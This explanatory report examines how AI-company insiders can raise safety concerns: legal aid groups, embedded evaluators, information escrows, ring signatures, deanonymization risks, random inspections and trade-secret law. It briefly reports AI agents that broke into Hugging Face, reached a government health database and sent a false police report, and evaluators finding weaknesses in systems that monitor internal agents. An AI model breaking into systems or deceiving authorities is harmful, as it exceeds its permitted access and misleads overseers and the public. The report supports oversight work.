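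An insider can get such advice from Psst, a nonprofit that focuses on people in technology and the US government. Psst aims to arrange a meeting with its legal team within five days, and the first consultation is free. She can stay anonymous but must provide a contact address that does not identify her. The lawyers check her account, help her gather suitable documents and work out a plan with her. They may then file a submission with a regulator, talk to Congress or introduce her to a journalist, and she can stop at any point. If she chose parallel disclosure, a lawyer could send the same report to the board and the regulator on the same day without naming her.

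Other organisations in AIWI's directory have longer records. The Government Accountability Project has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers over four decades. Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, and about half of its cases come from the technology industry. Protect, a British charity, advises on about 3,000 cases a year but is not a law firm, so an insider should ask whether privilege applies before sharing anything sensitive.

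Most of these organisations have no AI specialists. In *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, AIWI offers to introduce experts from the Third Opinion process to the insider's lawyers, where the law allows it. US courts sometimes extend privilege to an expert whom a lawyer needs in order to advise a client. The evaluator might then be able to discuss the details of the stopped test with a specialist, which she could not do through Third Opinion alone.

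Few insiders seem to know that this help exists. More than 90% of respondents to AIWI's survey could not name any support organisation. AIWI has also published case studies of whistleblowers at AI and technology companies, six of whom are named. Most of the six first reported their concerns internally. It is not publicly known whether three of them, including Shane Jones of Microsoft, had formal legal backing.

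Free legal consultations do not cover the cost of a lawsuit. Koch said that retaliation claims can last five to seven years, and recalled that Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, had to find about $400,000 for legal costs. In November 2025, AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* listed three organisations that offer financial support, mostly in the United States.

### Outside evaluators with access to the company

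Some outside evaluators can look at a company's records themselves, whereas advisers and lawyers depend on what the insider tells them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more assessments.

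Embedded evaluators can interview staff, send them questionnaires, attend meetings and use internal messaging channels. An employee can therefore tell them about a problem without filing a report or contacting anyone the company has not approved. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite evidence from outside the AI industry that employees sometimes tell reviewers about failings they have not shared with senior management. But they expect some employees to censor themselves. This is more likely if a manager sits in on the interview or can work out from the findings who said what.

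The evaluators' agreement with the company determines what they can pass on. Companies have good reason to set limits. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later exploited it to reach sensitive data held by the bank Capital One. Under the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The evaluators would tell readers whether the removed material affected their conclusions. A company could also negotiate much tighter terms, under which the public learns only that an assessment took place.

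The agreement also determines what evaluators can examine. Both early assessments were narrow, and at OpenAI the evaluators could not query the model involved in the break-in. An evaluator permitted to study agent monitoring may not be allowed to see the records of a model test. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to also cover model alignment, which would probably include the test in the invented example. The evaluator who saw that test being stopped could then tell an embedded assessor where to look, and the assessor could compare the job records with the published safety report.

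The company could hardly call that conversation a breach of confidentiality if it had invited the assessor to ask such questions. But it might still punish her for it, and the conversation alone probably would not count as a protected disclosure. To be protected, she would also have to tell the Attorney General or another recipient the law lists.

Outside evaluators may also find something they want to report themselves. Koch said in 2025 that it was unclear whether OpenAI allowed evaluation companies to use its internal whistleblowing system. More evaluators may soon face this question because, as Charnock and colleagues note, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

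### Information escrows

Some insiders would speak up if they knew a colleague would do the same. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed letting people deposit allegations with an intermediary, who keeps each one secret until someone else deposits a matching one. The intermediary then releases both to an authority that can act on them. Ayres and Unkovic applied the idea to sexual harassment, where each victim may stay silent because she thinks she is the only one or fears that nobody will believe her alone. The design removes the disadvantage of going first. It can also make the allegations more credible, because each person wrote hers without seeing the other.

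Psst offers a version of this to AI workers. It opened its online "safe" in January 2025, according to TIME. The depositor describes her concern on a device with no connection to her employer. She then chooses whether Psst's lawyers should read it immediately or only if a match arrives. Psst encrypts the description but leaves the company's name and the area of work readable so it can look for matches. When it finds one, the lawyers decrypt the deposits of those who asked for advice and contact each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to work together.

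A match in Psst's safe leads to legal advice, while a match in Ayres and Unkovic's design sends the allegations to an authority. Psst's depositors keep more control, but two people can match and still decide to report nothing. They must also trust Psst, because its lawyers hold the key and could in principle read a deposit early. Psst promises privilege for conversations with its lawyers and says it would fight any attempt to make it surrender deposits. It is less certain that privilege would cover a deposit no lawyer has read yet.

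In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab describes a stricter design that it developed with Psst. The system first checks that the depositor is a real insider. It then keeps the report unreadable until a set number of reports about the same company and subject have arrived.

An escrow also needs enough people to use it. Suppose that five people at the company in the invented example know that the test stopped early, and that each has a 10% chance of making a deposit, independently of the others. The chance that at least two make deposits is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 8%. The chance that exactly one does, and is never matched, is about 33%. If knowing that they would not come forward alone made each of them three times as likely to deposit, the chance of a match would rise to about 47%. An escrow for such small teams therefore works well only if it makes people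 much more willing to come forward. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Psst received a steady stream of submissions in its first few weeks, but submissions spread across many companies could produce very few matches.

Waiting is also risky, because the company in the example has already released the model. The evaluator knows that nobody finished the test, so she would gain little by waiting for a second person. The computing engineer would gain more, because he saw only that the runs had stopped on one cluster. If both made deposits, his job records would support her account, and she could tell the lawyers that the team had not finished the runs elsewhere. Combining accounts in this way may become more important as companies divide information between teams, a trend that Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* notes.

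An escrow can also help depositors prepare a parallel disclosure. Once two deposits match, the depositors could ask their lawyers to send both accounts to the board and the Attorney General on the same day. Neither recipient could then dismiss the concern as one employee's grievance.

### Acting without legal powers

AI companies can put legal pressure on independent groups, which have no power to make the companies answer questions. AIWI records that OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics. An unnamed AI company also sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Subpoenas also endanger insiders, because a group without legal privilege may have to hand over emails or notes that identify them.

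These groups can still publish what they learn, go to court, or complain to a regulator, as the watchdog group the Midas Project has done. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The groups want a court order restraining the companies, which they argue have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and no reliable way to control their models.

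They open their case with public evidence, citing press reports of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, and a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. No insider had to take a risk to provide this evidence, but it is better at showing that the technology is dangerous than at showing what a particular company knew or which safety tests it skipped.

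To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the groups, as private plaintiffs, must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit. The companies may well dispute that these groups met this requirement.

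If the case survives such objections, it will reach discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The groups could then obtain some of the evidence that a regulator could demand, though the companies would probably resist and the process could take years. An insider could help by telling the groups which records to request, but she would run the same legal risk as with any other report to a nonprofit. She would be in a stronger position if they called her as a witness, because she would then be answering a legal demand.

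## Staying anonymous while proving to be an insider

An anonymous report about a stopped safety test could come from a witness, a competitor or a stranger with a grudge. If the recipient can't tell which, they have little reason to act. The reporter can show that she works at the company by including details no outsider could know, but the company can then ask which of its staff knew them.

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) illustrates the problem with a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. If he signs the message with an ordinary digital signature, the journalist will believe him but also learn his name. If he sends it through a service that removes all identifying information, the journalist has no reason to think it came from the cabinet.

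AI companies are well equipped to search for the author of an anonymous disclosure. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarizes a story by The Information, which relied on one unnamed source. OpenAI's security team reportedly gives news articles about the company to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It then finds the files or channels that contain the leaked information and lists who had access to them. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A company could run the same search on a letter from a regulator.

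### A trusted intermediary

A reporter can prove her identity to someone who will vouch for her without naming her. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has such a procedure. According to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*, people who report anonymously must have a lawyer to be eligible for an award.

National Law Review describes the lawyer's role. The client shows the lawyer a valid passport or driving licence and signs a declaration that her submission is true, correct and complete. The lawyer checks the submission, certifies to the SEC that they have verified her identity, gives their own contact details in place of hers, and keeps the signed original. The client must also agree that the lawyer may name her if the SEC suspects she knowingly lied or used false documents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the lawyer must supply the signed form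 within seven days of a request. The SEC (2010) proposed the identity check and a declaration under penalty of perjury to deter false submissions.

A passport shows who the client is but not where she works, so a lawyer for an AI insider would also need to see something like an employment contract. The lawyer could then certify that the client works on safety testing at the company, and send the same certificate to the board, the regulator and the independent third party, which suits parallel disclosure well. SB 53 creates no such procedure, so each recipient would have to decide how far to trust the lawyer. The SEC's procedure may be open to some AI insiders. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) points out that they might qualify for the SEC's protection if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders.

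### An anonymous inbox

A reporter can use the European AI Office's online tool without giving her name. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that she can submit a report and supporting documents in any EU language through a secure inbox. She can then return to the inbox anonymously to check the office's progress and answer its questions.

According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) adds that the office should tell the reporter within fourteen working days whether it has the authority to handle the case. AIWI, which had advised on the tool's policies, found the safeguards promising but could not verify them in practice.

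The inbox lets her prove gradually that she is an insider, whereas someone who sends an anonymous letter has to decide at the outset how much to reveal. She might begin with a general account. Officials could then ask her something that only an employee would know and compare her answer with documents the company has already given them. They would learn whether to take her seriously before asking the company anything.

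### Ring signatures

A ring signature proves that one member of a group signed a message without showing which one. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced it as the answer to the cabinet member's problem. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo work at the same company and Ana wants to send a report. Each of them has a public key, which anyone can use to turn a number x into another number y. Only the owner of the matching secret key can get from y back to x. Ana signs as follows:

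1. She puts her message through a public formula that turns it into a short code. The code fixes a scrambling operation, E, which anyone who has the message can run forwards or backwards.
2. She picks a random starting number, v.
3. She picks random numbers x₂ for Ben and x₃ for Cleo, and uses their public keys to turn these into y₂ and y₃.
4. She calculates the only value of y₁ that satisfies E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v, where ⊕ is a simple way of combining two binary numbers. The calculation starts at v and returns to v, so it forms a closed ring.
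5. She uses her own secret key to get from y₁ back to x₁.
6. She sends the message with the three public keys, v, x₁, x₂ and x₃.

The recipient uses the public keys to turn each x into its y, works out E from the message and checks that the equation holds. Ana could choose two of the y values freely, but the equation then determined the third, and she needed a secret key to find an x that produces it. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with one of the three secret keys made it.

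The recipient cannot tell which number was the forced one. For any message and any v, the equation has a fixed set of solutions, and every member of the group would be equally likely to produce each of them. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could use the signature to improve their chance of guessing the signer beyond one in three, or one in 40 for a group of 40.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls for a "verifiably anonymous process", and a ring signature comes closer to that than a lawyer or an inbox does. Ana does not have to trust anyone to keep her name secret, although she still needs an untraceable way to send the message. Rivest and colleagues also described a version that would let her prove later that she was the author. She generates x₂ and x₃ from a secret number and publishes that number when she wants to identify herself. This could help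 her if the company dismissed her and she had to show a court that she had made the report. Unlike the standard version, however, this one would not protect her anonymity from an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Staff at AI companies can't easily use ring signatures today, because everyone in the group must already have a public key that the recipient can connect to them, and most employees don't have one. A company may issue keys for its internal systems, but a regulator can't check them without the company's help. Some engineers publish keys alongside their open-source code, but a group of only those engineers would be small and might not include the people who knew about the problem. A company could remove this obstacle by publishing a key for every employee.

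Ana also doesn't need Ben's or Cleo's permission to include them. That makes the method practical for someone acting alone, but it puts her colleagues under suspicion for a report they may never have seen and might disagree with. If she sends the report to several recipients, she should name the same group each time. Otherwise, anyone who saw two of the signatures could rule out every person who appeared in only one group.

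### How details narrow the search

A ring signature with 40 names gives little protection if only three of those people could have written the message. Protection depends on the anonymity set, the group of people who could be the author given the available evidence.

In the invented example, 40 people at the company knew of the loss-of-control test. Fewer may have known that it stopped early, but the company can't be sure who heard about it, so it starts with all 40 as possible sources. If the evaluator's report cited a document that only eight of them could open, and also described a meeting that three of those eight attended, the company could narrow its list to those three.

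| What the report contains | Possible authors | Chance of guessing the author at random |
|---|---|---|
| The test stopped early | 40 | 2.5% |
| The same, with a document cited | 8 | 12.5% |
| The same, with the meeting described | 3 | 33% |

These percentages treat everyone in the group as equally likely to be the source. In practice, a manager who remembers that the evaluator objected at the meeting will suspect her first.

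A detail is better proof of inside knowledge if outsiders would struggle to learn it, and more dangerous to reveal if few insiders know it, so the best proof is not always the most dangerous. The internal name of the test might be unknown outside the company but familiar to all 40 people. The evaluator could use it to show that she is an insider without narrowing the group of possible sources. The account of the meeting would add little proof and leave only three suspects. She could also tell the Attorney General what kind of record to demand rather than quote from a document that few people could open.

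Her writing could identify her too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could name 338 users of the forum Hacker News from summaries of their posts with names and links removed. The agents searched the web and correctly identified 67% of the users. About one in ten of their guesses was wrong, and each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledged that these users were easier to identify than most because all had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. In a more realistic test, the agents read partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists about their work and appeared to identify nine.

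A report to a regulator contains much less text than years of forum posts, but the company would be choosing among 40 people rather than everyone on the web, and it could compare the report with their emails and internal documents. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a partial defence. An agent inferred who had written news articles, partly from measurable features of style, and then used its reasoning to guide a rewrite that made the author harder to identify. An insider could instead ask her lawyer to write the report in the lawyer's own words. If she uses a language model, it should not be her employer's.

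These precautions matter more in parallel disclosure because one of the recipients is usually the company's board. A regulator can withhold the text of a report from the company, but the directors may hand it to the managers or lawyers who investigate. If the evaluator sends everyone the same account, it should contain only what she is willing to let her employer read.

### When recipients ask different questions

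A recipient can expose an insider without knowing who she is. In 2017, The Intercept received a top-secret document from an anonymous source and gave a copy to the US government while preparing its story. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), a government agency noticed that the pages looked creased, as if they had been printed and carried out by hand. The agency found that six people had printed the document, then checked their desk computers and found that one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the news outlet, as Government Executive (2017) reported.

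The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) stressed that the document had arrived anonymously and that the FBI's claims were unproven. Winner pleaded guilty the following year. The outlet could not have named her, but the copy it provided led investigators to six people, and the email records then singled out Winner.

Parallel disclosure creates the same danger whenever two recipients follow up separately. Suppose the evaluator has left the meeting out of her report. The Attorney General asks the company for the document the evaluator cited, which eight people could open. The independent third party asks about the manager's stated reason for stopping the test, which he had given in a message to ten people. Either question alone would leave at least seven other possible authors. But only two people are in both groups, so if the company assumes that one person informed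 both recipients, it has a 50% chance of picking her at random.

An overlap this small is to be expected. The evaluator is in both groups, along with seven of her 39 colleagues in one and nine in the other. If the two groups were otherwise unrelated, she would share the overlap with an average of 7 × 9 ÷ 39, or about 1.6 colleagues. If answering a third recipient's question placed her in another group of ten people, the average would fall to about 0.4, and she would often be the only person left. Real groups usually overlap more than this, because people who work closely together tend to see the same documents and messages.

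The company could also be wrong to assume that both reports came from the same person. If one employee informed the Attorney General and another informed the third party, neither need be among the employees who could have made both reports, and the company might punish someone who told nobody. The company is more likely to assume a single source if the reports arrive on the same day.

The evaluator can reduce the risk by giving every recipient the same few details and asking to see their questions before they go to the company. An anonymous inbox makes this possible, and a lawyer who handles contact with every recipient can spot questions that together could identify her, which no single recipient would notice. Recipients can help by asking for more than they need. A request for the records of every safety test on the model would include the stopped test without pointing to the eight people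 who could open one document.

### Why some inspections should happen without a report

Even a broad request can reveal that somebody has reported. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an authority, a party that may be misbehaving and a potential whistleblower. The misbehaving party can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the authority intervenes. The paper shows that if the authority responds too readily to reports, these threats become more effective and the reports can stop altogether.

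Suppose a manager tells the only employee who saw him break a rule that he will ruin her career if inspectors ever arrive. If the regulator inspects only after a report, she is safe as long as she says nothing, and certain to suffer if she reports. The manager loses nothing by making the threat, because he never has to carry it out against an employee who stays silent.

If the regulator also inspects one in three companies about which it has received no report, silence no longer guarantees the employee's safety. Reporting then raises her risk of punishment from one in three to certainty, instead of from zero to certainty. To keep his threat credible, the manager would also have to punish a silent employee one time in three, and could lose good staff or face lawsuits. If the regulator also left a third of reports without any visible response, reporting would raise the employee's risk from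 one in three to two in three.

The extra inspections also make each inspection weaker evidence that somebody reported. If insiders report ten of 100 companies and the regulator inspects only those ten, each of them can infer that it has an informant. If the regulator also inspects 30 of the other 90, only a quarter of its 40 inspections follow a report. An inspected company with eight equally likely suspects would then have about a 3% chance of being right about any one of them, down from 12.5%.

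The regulator would have to carry out 30 inspections that no report had prompted. If each took one inspector three weeks, as METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic did, they would take 90 weeks of work, and most would require cooperation from companies that had done nothing wrong. Some might uncover problems nobody had reported. Leaving reports unanswered would take less work, but a regulator could hardly justify it if a report described a catastrophic risk. For AI companies, extra inspections are therefore the better way to protect reporters.

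A field experiment supports the idea that people speak more freely when an apparent complaint might not be theirs. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a telephone survey of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. According to VoxDev, the survey asked 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors. For some workers, it automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. The researchers knew how often this happened and could correct for it when estimating the true rate. Compared with direct questioning, the method increased reports of physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5% of workers to about 6%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8% to nearly 7%. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers were already more willing to mention, rose by 45%.

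Those workers were answering a survey about a common kind of mistreatment. An AI insider has to come forward on her own, and a report about one test at one company is much easier to trace. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people's willingness to speak under cover than about how many inspections a regulator would need to provide that cover.

Extra inspections protect reporters only if they look the same as inspections that follow a report. If the Attorney General had never asked any company for test records, a request to the evaluator's employer would stand out. Parallel disclosure makes it harder to believe that the inquiries are a coincidence. If two recipients each had a one-in-three chance of contacting the company without a report, independently of each other, both would do so only one time in nine. The recipients could make the connection less obvious by contacting the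 company some weeks apart, if the danger allowed the delay.

Regulators already have some routine contact with developers. Kodama and Chen note that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An official could ask about one of these summaries without suggesting that an insider had complained. But the summaries do not have to cover risks from models released to the public, so a question about the test in the evaluator's published safety report might still look like it came from a tip.

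## What confidential information a reporter may share

A confidentiality agreement usually covers almost everything an employee learns at work, including the fact that a safety test stopped early. The law still lets her share some of it with certain recipients. She can often give a regulator material that the company could sue her for giving to a nonprofit. If she reports a concern to both, she may therefore have to give the nonprofit less detail.

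### Four kinds of restricted information

Most of what an insider knows is ordinary confidential material, such as test schedules, staff messages and the names of the people who made a decision. Usually only her contract restricts sharing it. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1107.1. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with the federal whistleblower bill, pointed out that companies therefore can't undo the law's protections with broad non-disclosure agreements. SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent reports under the older section 1102.5, but only for covered employees. Anyone else would have to rely on section 1102.5 itself, which the Legislature's summary describes as banning rules, regulations and policies that prevent reporting. A court would probably treat an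 agreement that every employee signs as a policy.

A trade secret is confidential business information, such as a training method, that gives a company an edge over competitors who don't know it. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that a company's safety procedures might also qualify, but that their results, such as a finding of substantial risk, might not. On that reasoning, an insider could probably report that a test had stopped without revealing a trade secret, but the test's design might be one.

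Some details would help someone cause harm, whether or not they are also trade secrets, such as prompts that get a model to help with a weapon or a weakness in the security protecting its parameters. SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to public safety, cybersecurity, national security and trade secrets. A dangerous detail sent to one office could therefore reach several. An insider can reduce the risk by describing what a weakness makes possible without explaining how to exploit it, and offering to give a specialist the rest.

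Legally privileged material includes the company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee can't waive it. If she sends a regulator a privileged memo, the company may try to stop the regulator from using it, and the dispute could delay the investigation. She can still report facts she knows independently of the memo.

Classified material is more dangerous for a reporter, because disclosing it without authorisation can be a crime. Only people with the right security clearance and a need to know may receive it, so a state whistleblower hotline is the wrong place for it. An insider on a classified government project would normally consult a lawyer with clearance, then go to the agency's inspector general. SB 53 may not help her, since it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal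 body.

For an employee in California, the general position is as follows.

| | Regulator | Her own lawyer | Independent organisation | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidential material | Yes, in a protected report | Generally yes, to get advice | Only with the company's permission | Only with the company's permission |
| Trade secrets | Yes, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | Yes, on the same conditions | Only with the company's permission | No |
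| Details that would help someone cause harm | Only what the regulator needs, by a secure route | Only what the advice requires | A general description at most, if her contract allows it | No |
| Privileged material | The underlying facts, but generally not the legal advice | She should ask before handing over documents | No | No |
| Classified material | Only officials authorised to see it | Only a lawyer authorised to see it | No, unless it is authorised to see it | No |

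### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created a federal immunity for whistleblowers, in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) (official text on GovInfo). It protects an insider from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she meets the conditions set out in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*. She must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, and must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

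The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, provided that she files any document containing it under seal and does not otherwise disclose it without a court order. PolicyRisk notes that the immunity treats contractors and consultants as employees, although California's whistleblower protections exclude them. A contractor who tested a model could therefore give the Attorney General a trade secret without breaking trade-secret law, but she could still lose her contract for doing so.

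In any agreement that restricts the use of confidential information, employers must mention the immunity or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company that doesn't can still sue the employee, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the federal trade-secret statute. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access to the information. An insider can describe a file she opened in the course of her work, but the immunity won't protect her from the consequences of breaking into a restricted folder to find more evidence.

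The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it does not extend to reports of dangerous but lawful conduct. Suppose a safety researcher has reasonable cause to believe that her company's lawful conduct poses a catastrophic risk. SB 53 protects her from retaliation if she tells the Attorney General, but the federal immunity does not apply if her report reveals a secret training method. If the company sued her over the secret, she would have to argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, or that trade-secret law did not forbid the disclosure for some other reason.

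SB 53 narrows this gap by placing more legal requirements on developers. The evaluator in the invented example suspects that her company made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, so she suspects a violation. She can rely on the immunity even if the company later shows that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The statute's immunity covers disclosures to government officials and attorneys, and a nonprofit is neither. The statute allows a disclosure to reach an official "directly or indirectly", so an insider might argue that she used the nonprofit as a messenger. That argument would be weak if she had also asked for the nonprofit's opinion, because she would no longer have disclosed the secret solely to report a violation to the government. She would be safer with a nonprofit whose lawyers agreed to advise her, such as Psst, because she would then be disclosing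 the secret to an attorney. The statute doesn't mention foreign officials, so an employee in California who sends a trade secret to the European AI Office can't count on the immunity either.

Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the immunity to information about significant risks to the public, whether or not anyone has broken the law. They work for groups that advise whistleblowers or campaign for AI safety. Companies usually object that whistleblowers would expose valuable secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that few known whistleblowers have done so, but this evidence is limited because a confidential report containing a secret might never become public. Their better argument is that insiders could still share secrets only with authorities, which are unlikely to pass them to a competitor.

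US safety rules for highly hazardous chemicals require employers to make trade secrets available for incident investigations and compliance audits, but employers can ask the recipients to sign confidentiality agreements. A similar rule for AI could let approved independent organisations examine trade secrets.

### OpenAI's agreements

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement can restrict criticism that reveals nothing confidential. A former employee who used only published documents to argue that a company was careless could still breach a promise not to disparage it.

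OpenAI used to ask departing employees for such a promise. Those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The company removed the agreements after they became public.

In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's agreements. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees said that OpenAI had imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made staff give up awards Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They argued that this breached an SEC rule against preventing people from reporting possible violations to the agency. A consent requirement can deter reports even if the company always agrees, because employees must first tell the company that they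 plan to report.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Wilson and colleagues found this kind of assurance incomplete. The company had said it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but it was unclear whether it had promised not to punish people for making them, and the assurance did not seem to cover disclosures to Congress. The complaint was still unresolved when they wrote in June 2025.

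A confidentiality agreement can silence people even if a court would not enforce it. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who had not known about any government channels for whistleblowers and thought that "utilizing them would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". One quotation can't show how common this belief is, but an employee who holds it is unlikely to make a report, so she may never learn that the law would have allowed it.

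Companies can also enforce such restrictions after someone has gone public. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a book about the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the restriction was still in force. At an event in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook and let the other speaker answer.

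### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI made its internal whistleblowing policy public in October 2024, before any other frontier developer had done so. In January 2026, it replaced the three-page document with a 13-page one, which AIWI judged the most comprehensive policy any frontier company had published (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations for improving the earlier version, and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

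The new policy gives much more guidance on outside reporting than the old one. It links to the California Attorney General's whistleblower page and has provisions for the EU, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It also treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as breaches of the company's safety framework and gaps in its efforts to find dangerous behaviour before release. The evaluator's concern about an unfinished test would fit this category. AIWI's list of improvements does not include permission to share confidential material with an independent organisation, the third recipient that the Right to Warn signers wanted.

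AIWI also found that the policy did not explicitly commit OpenAI to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The company may do these things anyway, and the law applies regardless, but an employee who reads only the policy may not know what she is entitled to.

OpenAI also has not promised to refrain from claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report and the investigation that follows. If company lawyers took part in those discussions, an employee might be unable to use the records in a retaliation case, though she could still testify about what she saw before she made the report.

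Anthropic published its policy in late 2025. AIWI says it covers failures to comply with the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That is a narrower scope than OpenAI's policy has, but a narrow internal policy does not limit what staff can tell a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that Anthropic stated more clearly than OpenAI that confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports. An insider deciding whether to contact the Attorney General would find that statement more useful than a detailed account of the internal process.

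Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by 27 January 2026, when AIWI released its assessment. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish them. AIWI thinks the unpublished policies are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's, but nobody outside the companies can check. Applicants can't compare the policies before taking a job, and a lawyer advising an insider has to rely on whatever documents the insider can lawfully provide.

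### What happens to a report after a regulator receives it

The Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from California's public records law because releasing the information in them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption also covers companies' reports of critical safety incidents and their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

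SB 53's exemption does not clearly cover everyone who reports an AI company. The computing engineer in the invented example is not a covered employee, so his report to the Attorney General under section 1102.5 falls outside its wording. Other exemptions, such as the one for investigation files, would probably keep the report from the public while the state investigated. But he can be less certain than the evaluator that his report will stay confidential, so he has more reason to leave out anything that would do damage if a journalist obtained it.

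From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce annual summaries of covered employees' reports. The summaries must combine the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality. In a year with only two or three reports, even the general subject of each could reveal which company it concerned, so the Attorney General might publish little more than the number of reports.

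Companies can also redact the documents that SB 53 makes them publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original for five years. An insider who knows that a redacted passage contradicts the published text can tell the Attorney General which passage to ask for, without having to copy it.

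### What redactions cost the public

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's staff gave it extensive non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

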